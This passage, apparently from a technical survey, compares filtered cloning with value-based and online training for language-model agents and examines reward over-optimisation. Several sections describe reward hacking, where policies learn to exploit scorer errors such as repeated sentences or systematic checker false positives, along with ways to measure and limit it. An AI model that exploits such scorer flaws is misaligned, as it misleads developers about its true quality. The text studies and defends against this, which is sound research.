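| Complete method | 58.0 |
| Features from older image and text models | 47.6 |
| Critic trained on final outcomes, without bootstrapping | 37.5 |
| Policy gradient instead of imitating the best of 16 | 37.5 |
| No training on screen changes | 31.9 |
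| Weighted regression instead of imitating the best of 16 | 19.4 |

Filtered cloning, at 43.8%, beat four of the five altered versions. Performance fell by 20 points without bootstrapping, which is the best evidence here that value estimates help because episodes overlap. A bootstrapped target draws on other attempts that passed through similar screens, whereas a final outcome reflects everything that happened later in a single attempt.

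The result for weighted regression is harder to interpret. Bai and colleagues suggest that the method stays too close to the data, but that alone wouldn't explain a score below the starting agent's 25.0%. DigiRL reached 47.6% with a form of weighted regression, so the problem was probably the particular combination of critic and settings.

### New requests and new levels

Several of these tests give the agent requests that were not in its training data, and value learning has sometimes done worse than cloning on such requests. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained WebShop agents on 452 human demonstrations and tested them on 500 new instructions. On the new instructions, cloning achieved a higher average score and success rate than conservative Q-learning or batch-constrained Q-learning, which restricts its choices to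 actions that are likely in the data. Batch-constrained Q-learning had succeeded slightly more often than cloning on the training instructions.

Cloning suits human demonstrations because most of them are worth copying. To test weaker data, Mediratta and colleagues used Procgen, 16 video games with computer-generated levels. They mixed a million steps from an expert and from an agent half as good, across 200 levels. Cloning still outperformed three value-based methods and the Decision Transformer on new levels. But when they trained and tested on a single level with mixed data, offline reinforcement learning matched or beat cloning in most games.

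Value learning showed its usual advantage on mediocre data only when the test level was the same as the training level. Cloning also did better on the 200 training levels themselves, which suggests that the value-based methods had trouble fitting such varied data. An offline method may fail to beat cloning because the data contain too little information or because the method overfits its value estimates, according to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*.

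Every method benefited from more varied training levels. With the number of steps fixed at a million, raising the number of training levels from 200 towards 100,000 substantially improved results on new levels. Collecting ten times as many steps from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. For a language agent, this suggests using a limited budget to cover more kinds of request before recording more attempts at each.

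### Fresh episodes and tuning

One reply to Levine's case is that many reported gains come from fresh sampling or more elaborate tuning, and would shrink if filtered cloning had them too. ArCHer's best-known result supports the point about fresh sampling, because it came from an online experiment. ArCHer needed fewer than 1,000 samples to reach a Twenty Questions score that PPO needed more than 100,000 to reach. Offline, its lead over filtered cloning was only 1.3 questions.

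However, filtered cloning also had fresh episodes in ArCHer's online experiments, where it repeatedly imitated the best 10% of recent attempts. It improved quickly and then levelled off, while ArCHer kept improving and finished ahead on the four harder tasks. New data alone can't explain that gap. It also can't explain Digi-Q's lead, since Digi-Q collected no new episodes and still roughly matched the version of DigiRL that did.

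The objection about tuning is harder to dismiss. Digi-Q depends on a special training stage for its features, a specific type of critic and a specific method for improving the policy. Its ablations vary these parts but leave filtered cloning unchanged. Digi-Q's policy also learns from 16 proposed actions per screen, whereas the filtered clone trains only on the stored one. That is a legitimate benefit of having a critic, but it means the experiment compares two complete systems and doesn't isolate the effect of the loss.

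The evidence also comes from a small group of researchers, as Levine co-wrote the papers on ArCHer, Q-SFT and Digi-Q. All three used models that are now small or old, mainly GPT-2 and early versions of LLaVA, an open vision-language model.

### Crediting individual steps in newer agents

More recent work on agents has mostly kept online training and changed how it assigns credit. GRPO gives every token equal credit, which is crude when an agent takes dozens of steps. *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) refines this without training a critic. Its method, HCAPO, shows the model how an episode ended and measures the probability the model then assigns to each earlier action.

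For an action $a_t$, the hindsight score $h_t$ is the model's average probability per token (a geometric mean, sharpened by a temperature) when the prompt includes the successful outcome. HCAPO divides the score by its average over the episode and clips the result:

$$\rho_t = \mathrm{clip}\left(\frac{h_t}{\frac{1}{T}\sum_k h_k},\; C_{\min},\; C_{\max}\right), \qquad Q_t = \rho_t\, \gamma^{T-t} R$$

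It then standardises $Q_t$ within the group of episodes and adds the result, multiplied by a chosen weight, to GRPO's advantage. In successful episodes it removes any negative correction, so that an unreliable hindsight score doesn't penalise a step that may have been useful.

With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, HCAPO succeeded on 73.8% of WebShop tasks and 91.4% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 66.1% and 77.6% for GRPO. Spreading credit over neighbouring steps raised HCAPO's ALFWorld result to 96.9%. HCAPO and GRPO both collect new episodes, so fresh data doesn't explain the difference. The gains are larger than those Xiong and colleagues found from changing the loss on single maths answers, as one would expect if credit assignment matters more in long tasks.

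HCAPO's hindsight ratio is a rough approximation. In theory, the ratio should compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome. HCAPO instead compares the action with others in the same episode. Suppose a routine action has a probability of 0.9 whether or not the model knows the outcome, and the episode's average score is 0.5. The correct ratio is 1, but HCAPO's is 1.8, so the action gets extra credit for being predictable.

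HCAPO also can't pick out the good steps in a failed episode if failure earns a reward of zero, because $Q_t$ is then zero at every step. *Retrospective In-Context Learning for Temporal Credit Assignment with Large Language Models* instead handles failures through its written feedback on each action. On four grid-world tasks, its online version matched the final performance of conventional reinforcement learning with far fewer samples.

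The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a closer offline counterpart, BCPG-NSA. This method splits long reasoning traces into segments and uses a language model and a step-level reward model to find correct steps inside failed attempts. It then trains on those steps with an offline loss that keeps the policy close to the data. This recovers some of the data that filtering on the final score would discard, but the result depends on whether the two models can recognise a good step.

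## What happens when the reward model is wrong

The phone agent in Digi-Q received a reward whenever Gemini 1.5 Pro classified a task as completed, even if the classification was wrong. All learned scorers and many automatic checkers make mistakes. A loss that is better at raising the score may also be better at training the model to exploit those mistakes, so the loss that achieves the higher reward can produce the worse model.

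Over-optimisation means that the score keeps rising while true quality stalls or falls. To measure it, researchers usually use a second reward model as a stand-in for true quality. A large "gold" model replaces the human judges and labels the training data for a smaller "proxy" model. The policy trains only against the proxy, and researchers then score its responses with both models. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the best-known experiments of this kind, in which Gao and colleagues plotted both scores against the policy's KL divergence from its starting point. The gap between the two curves shows how far the policy is exploiting quirks of the proxy.

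### How far each loss moves the policy

Because an ideal filter scales up every accepted response equally, its KL cost depends only on the accepted fraction:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^\tau \,\|\, \mu) = -\log P_\mu(R > \tau)$$

In the running example, the 0.7 filter accepts a fifth of the samples and moves the policy 1.61 nats. If no two scores tie, one round of ideal best-of-$N$ cloning moves the policy $\log N - (N-1)/N$ nats, which is only 2.3, 3.6 and 5.9 nats for the 25, 100 and 1,000 candidates per sentence in ReST's datasets.

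Exponential weighting gets more reward than the filter at the same KL divergence. At a temperature of 0.12 it reaches a mean reward of 0.90 at a KL divergence of 1.63 nats, while the filter reaches 0.85 at 1.61. This holds in general because exponential weights maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, as Zeng and colleagues also show. No policy can earn more reward at the same divergence, because it would then score higher on that objective.

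The argument relies on the scores being correct. Suppose response D is a translation that repeats a sentence, and the scorer gives it 1.0 when its true quality is 0.2. The other three scores are correct.

| Target | Mean score | Mean true quality | Distance from $\mu$ (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour policy | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Filter at 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Filter at 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.65 | 1.61 |
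| Filter at 0.9 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 3.00 |
| A-LoL's advantage weights | 0.79 | 0.58 | 1.01 |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.2 | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.87 |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.42 | 1.63 |
| Exponential weights, temperature 0.05 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 2.73 |

At about 1.6 nats, exponential weighting now has a higher score than the 0.7 filter but much lower quality. It moves probability efficiently towards the highest score, which is wrong here. The filter treats C and D alike, so it gives D less weight.

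The filter has no general advantage. If the scorer had overrated C in the same way and been right about D, true quality would be 0.70 with exponential weights and 0.40 with the filter. But large errors are more likely among the highest scores, because choosing high scores also chooses responses that the scorer happened to overrate. If quality and error are independent and normally distributed with the same spread, a response that scores two points above average is expected to be only one point better than average.

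The size of the largest errors also matters. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that when very large errors are sufficiently rare (a "light-tailed" distribution), weakening the KL penalty can make the best policy's true quality arbitrarily high. With heavy-tailed errors, some policies earn arbitrarily high reward while being no better than the base model. For example, raising the probability of a one-in-a-million response to 1% adds only 0.08 nats of KL divergence. If the scorer wrongly gives that response a reward of 1,000, the mean reward rises by 10, even though the quality of the other 99% of responses is unchanged. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested were consistent with light-tailed errors. A filter avoids this problem because a response with a reward of 1,000 counts no more than one that barely passes.

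In the toy case, online reinforcement learning without a KL penalty would end at D, 3.00 nats away. In a real model, the scorer's highest-rated response can be much further away. Naive REINFORCE on stored failures has no finite target.

### Repeated rounds

When each filter is stricter than the one before and the model fits every filtered set exactly, the KL divergences add up. The 0.7 filter adds 1.61 nats. Sampling from the resulting policy and filtering at 0.9 keeps a quarter of the new samples, which adds another 1.39 nats. The total is 3.00 nats, the same as filtering the original samples at 0.9.

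Sampling again lets the policy reach regions that a single batch would rarely contain. Five rounds that each accept 10% of the latest samples add up to 11.5 nats. To go equally far in one step, a developer would need about 100,000 samples per prompt to find one acceptable response.

Repeated exponential weighting moves the policy faster still. Two rounds at a temperature of 0.2 have the same target as one round at 0.1, because the exponents add. In the toy case, the first round moves the policy 0.87 nats and both rounds together move it 1.91 nats.

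Restarting from the base checkpoint does not change these ideal targets, because the latest policy still supplies the training data. A KL penalty can limit how far the policy moves in total only if its reference remains the original model. If each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference, the policy can move the same distance again every round.

### What human raters thought of ReST

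Gulcehre and colleagues tested whether higher reward meant better translations. Human raters saw a source sentence with two translations, one from the supervised model and one from a ReST variant, and scored each translation from 0 to 6. Every variant clearly beat the supervised model, but the ranking by human score did not match the ranking by reward. Raters scored a variant with one Grow step highest, even though a second Grow step raised the reward further.

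BVMPO earned less reward than cloning but did well with the raters. Gulcehre and colleagues think its value function and KL penalty prevented it from overfitting to the reward model. The experiment cannot separate the effects of the two, and the penalty had almost disappeared by the end of training. Still, the result narrows ReST's main finding, because cloning raised the reward model's score the most but did not necessarily produce the best translations.

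The reward model was least reliable on poor translations. Its scores varied widely for translations the raters scored 3 or lower, so some of these could pass a filter. Gulcehre and colleagues suspect that the model's training data contained too few bad translations. Scoring without a human reference also made the reward easier to exploit.

Before training, they ran "unit tests" on the scorer with hand-made cases, such as shuffled and repeated sentences. Even the scorer they chose sometimes gave a translation a higher reward when they repeated the sentence, whether or not the original translation was good.

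PPO's drop of nearly 8 BLEU points had already suggested that it was exploiting the scorer. It also quickly learned to exploit BLEU and BLEURT, another translation metric, when they were the reward.

Choosing the best of 200 translations from a model trained with three Improve steps gave the maximum reward of 1, higher than the human reference translations received. Some of the chosen translations may have been better than the references. But once every chosen translation has the maximum score, the reward model can't measure any further improvement from training.

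### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Newer experiments have tried to establish how much optimisation a reward model can withstand. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, relate that amount to the data behind the reward model. They drew 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and a 70-billion-parameter gold model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of them. Proxy models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters learned from these labels. Whether Aouad and colleagues selected the best of $N$ responses or weighted them exponentially, the gain in gold reward roughly followed

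$$\text{gain} \;\propto\; \sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of labelled pairs and $K$ is the KL budget. The formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

The theory treats alignment as picking from many responses whose true rewards are independent and normally distributed. A policy that may move only $K$ nats cannot gain more than $\sqrt{2K}$ standard deviations of reward. The number of labels also limits the gain, because the policy can do no better than average among responses it has no information about. This second limit grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles $\log M$, so the limit rises by only about 41%.

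Aouad and colleagues recommend a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, where $p$ is the share of responses that are relevant to a typical prompt and $M$ is the number of comparisons. If $p$ were one in a thousand, 300,000 comparisons would allow a budget of about 5.7 nats, roughly the KL divergence produced by taking the best of 800 samples. A single ReST round fits within such a budget more easily than several rounds. Because $p is hard to know, the rule is more useful for showing how the budget should grow with $M$ than for setting its size.

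Proxy scores can also rank methods in the wrong order. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compared three reward models by letting each choose the best of up to 405 responses to 1,000 prompts. A standard reward model gave its own choices the highest scores of the three, but the gold model rated those choices lowest. Like the experiments by Aouad and colleagues, this one selected among finished responses and did not fine-tune a policy on them. A model that cloned the selected responses perfectly would show the same mismatch between proxy and gold scores.

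Online training can move the policy much further from its starting point. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter model with PPO and a very small KL penalty. The gold reward of the first-round policies collapsed and became negative beyond about 200 nats. This figure is not directly comparable with the 5 nats of best-of-405 selection, because selection shifts the policy only according to the score, whereas PPO can also change features of the text that have little effect on the score.

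Training with offline preference losses can also lead to over-optimisation. Aouad and colleagues cite earlier work in which quality rose and then fell during direct preference training, even though there was no separate reward model. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that a 6.9-billion-parameter model over-optimised less than a 1-billion-parameter one under such losses. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the reward implied by a DPO-trained policy can differ sharply from human intent at high KL.

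*Inference-Time Alignment in Diffusion Models with Reward-Guided Generation* (2025) argues that cloning should be safer than PPO for image-generating models and similar systems. Its reason is that supervised training towards a fixed target can use data from any source, while PPO trains the model on its own samples, which can drift away from natural data. For text, the argument applies best to a single round of filtered cloning, because after several rounds the cloned model's training data also come from a policy that has drifted.

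### Right answers from wrong reasoning

An automatic checker that checks only the final answer accepts flawed solutions when that answer is correct, as in Setlur and colleagues' experiments, although automatic checkers seem harder to exploit than learned reward models. *Gazal-R1* (2025), which trains a medical model on multiple-choice questions, lists the same limitation.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured how often mathematical solutions that pass an answer check are flawed. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions per problem, and a program accepted those whose final answers matched the known ones. Three mathematics PhDs then judged 100 accepted solutions from each of three groups, defined by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. The figures are the percentages of these accepted solutions that each judge considered incorrect.

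| Judge | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0 | 35.0 | 49.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8 | 18.4 | 24.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7 | 9.5 | 12.6 |

The pattern follows from the arithmetic of rare successes. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that a solution is truly correct and $\epsilon$ the chance that the checker accepts an incorrect one. The share of accepted solutions that are flawed is

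$$\frac{(1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}{\alpha + (1-\alpha)\,\epsilon}$$

If $\epsilon$ is 2%, this share is 2% when half of all solutions are correct, 28% when one in 20 is, and 80% when one in 200 is. Quotas and adaptive sampling increase the proportion of training examples that come from hard prompts, so they also bring in more flawed solutions.

It is less clear how much these solutions harm training. Rao and colleagues trained a Llama 3.1 model with repeated rounds of DPO, using 16 samples per problem. Average accuracy on five maths benchmarks fell from 21.5% after the first round to 20.7% after the fourth, a drop they attribute to lucky guesses in the training data. But when every run used the same number of training pairs, accuracy was 21.3% with two samples per problem and 21.4% with 16. On Qwen3-4B, 16 samples gave the best result.

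A fifth of the reference answers were then replaced with "0". With sixteen samples per problem, 28.1% of searches found a solution that matched a corrupted answer, compared with 4.3% with two. Yet the sixteen-sample model finished at 19.1% accuracy and the two-sample model at 12.7%. Drawing more samples produced more false positives, but in this test it also produced enough good examples to outweigh them.

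Checkers differ greatly in the mistakes they make. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) found that, on 500 MATH problems, a rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 52 right ones, for instance because the answer was a decimal instead of a fraction. A language model acting as judge wrongly accepted 168 answers and wrongly rejected 81. In another dataset, *TinyV* (2025) found that 38.5% of the responses one rule-based checker marked wrong were right.

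The rule-based checker's lack of false positives is consistent with the mathematicians' 28% to 49%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) points out that a right answer with flawed steps counts as an error only if the developer also wants valid reasoning.

The same paper distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, which a policy can learn to trigger. Suppose one solution in twenty is correct, and the checker accepts every correct solution and 2% of wrong ones. If those errors have no pattern that the model can learn, ideal filtered cloning raises the share of correct solutions to 72% after one round and 99% after two, because most of the new wrong solutions fail the next check. If the accepted wrong solutions all use the same trick, the model can learn it, and those solutions pass every time. The share then stays at 72% however many more rounds the developer runs. *Where the Verifier Fails*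 (2026) warns that the pattern of errors matters more than the overall rate, and that systematic false positives can lead to anything from a plateau to collapse.

### Retraining the scorer

Gulcehre and colleagues suggested retraining the reward model between rounds, which would keep the reward fixed only within a round. Wolf and colleagues tested this idea with PPO over four rounds. In each round, they collected new preferences on the current policy's responses and trained a new proxy reward model. A 7-billion-parameter gold model provided the preferences in place of human judges.

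The gap between proxy and gold reward narrowed but did not close, and most methods gained little after the third round. Training each new proxy on the preferences from all rounds worked better than using only the latest ones. Restarting the policy from the original supervised model was the most reliable choice. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy and trained on samples of the earlier preference data, the policy over-optimised again in the second round, and its mean gold reward stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth.

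Restarting the policy discarded what it had learned from the old proxy's mistakes, and the new proxy had already been trained on examples of those mistakes. Restarting lacks this benefit when the reward stays fixed. The proxies had only 70 to 160 million parameters, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger models.

### Pessimistic scores and chi-squared penalties

A pessimistic method lowers a response's score when that score is uncertain. One way is to train several reward models and use the lowest of their scores. In a filtering loop, a response would then have to pass the filter under every model. Wolf and colleagues tried taking the minimum over the proxy reward models from successive rounds. With the larger proxies, this came close to pooling all the preference data. Taking the minimum can't help when all the proxies share an error, such as a bias towards long responses.

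*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) makes the reward model itself pessimistic. It notes that best-of-$N$ selection is already mildly pessimistic when $N$ is small, because the chosen response cannot be very unusual for the base model. It also notes that the risk of reward hacking grows with $N$.

A chi-squared penalty instead changes how the loss measures distance:

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\mu(y)} - 1$$

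The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the probability ratio $\pi/\mu$, while the chi-squared divergence averages the ratio itself, so it grows much more when a rare response becomes common. Raising a response's probability from one in a million to 1% gives a KL divergence of 0.08 nats but a chi-squared divergence of about 100. In the toy case, the 0.7 filter and exponential weights at a temperature of 0.12 have nearly equal KL divergences, but their chi-squared divergences are 4.0 and 6.9.

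This penalty also limits the damage from a wrong score. Let $e(y)$ be the scorer's error on a response. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e] \;\le\; \sqrt{\big(1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \mu)\big)\; \mathbb{E}_\mu[e^2]}$$

The limit on the new policy's average overestimate therefore depends on the reward model's typical (root-mean-square) error and the policy's chi-squared divergence. Developers can estimate both from stored samples, provided they have trustworthy labels for some of them. If the typical error on those samples is 0.1, a policy with a divergence of 4 can have an average overestimate of at most 0.22. For the 0.9 filter, whose divergence is 19, the limit is 0.45. The penalty also makes rare responses harder to learn, even when they are truly excellent. A developer who labels too few samples may miss a rare, large error and calculate a limit that is too low.

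### Checking the filtered set

A developer can test the scorer before generating any training data. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends searching for wrong completions that a checker accepts, which it calls silent false positives. *Where the Verifier Fails* describes a simple test in which someone changes the meaning of a correct answer. If the checker still accepts the answer, the checker has an error. ReST's unit tests were a manual form of this kind of check.

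Reward hacking is also easier to check for in filtered cloning than in online training, because the complete training set exists before the model changes. Gulcehre and colleagues point out this benefit of separating the Grow and Improve steps. People can read the accepted responses and compare them with the rejected ones. If the accepted responses are much longer or more repetitive, the filter may be selecting for length or repetition.

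Reading 60 random responses gives a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of a flaw that affects 5% of the set. Responses to hard prompts deserve more of the reading, because the mathematicians found the most flawed solutions there. Language models can check many more responses than people can, but they miss flaws. On the hardest group in Rao and colleagues' experiment, one model judge reported only half of the flaws that the mathematicians did, and the other reported only a quarter.

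Rao and colleagues also automate part of the inspection. Their method has the model correct failed solutions, then removes the final answer from each correction. It keeps the correction only if the model reaches the right answer again from the remaining steps. Dropping this check lowered accuracy from 22.2% to 21.0%. But the corrected solutions helped only when paired with the failed originals for DPO. Cloning them gave 11.0%, below the untrained model's 17.9%, even though they had passed the check.
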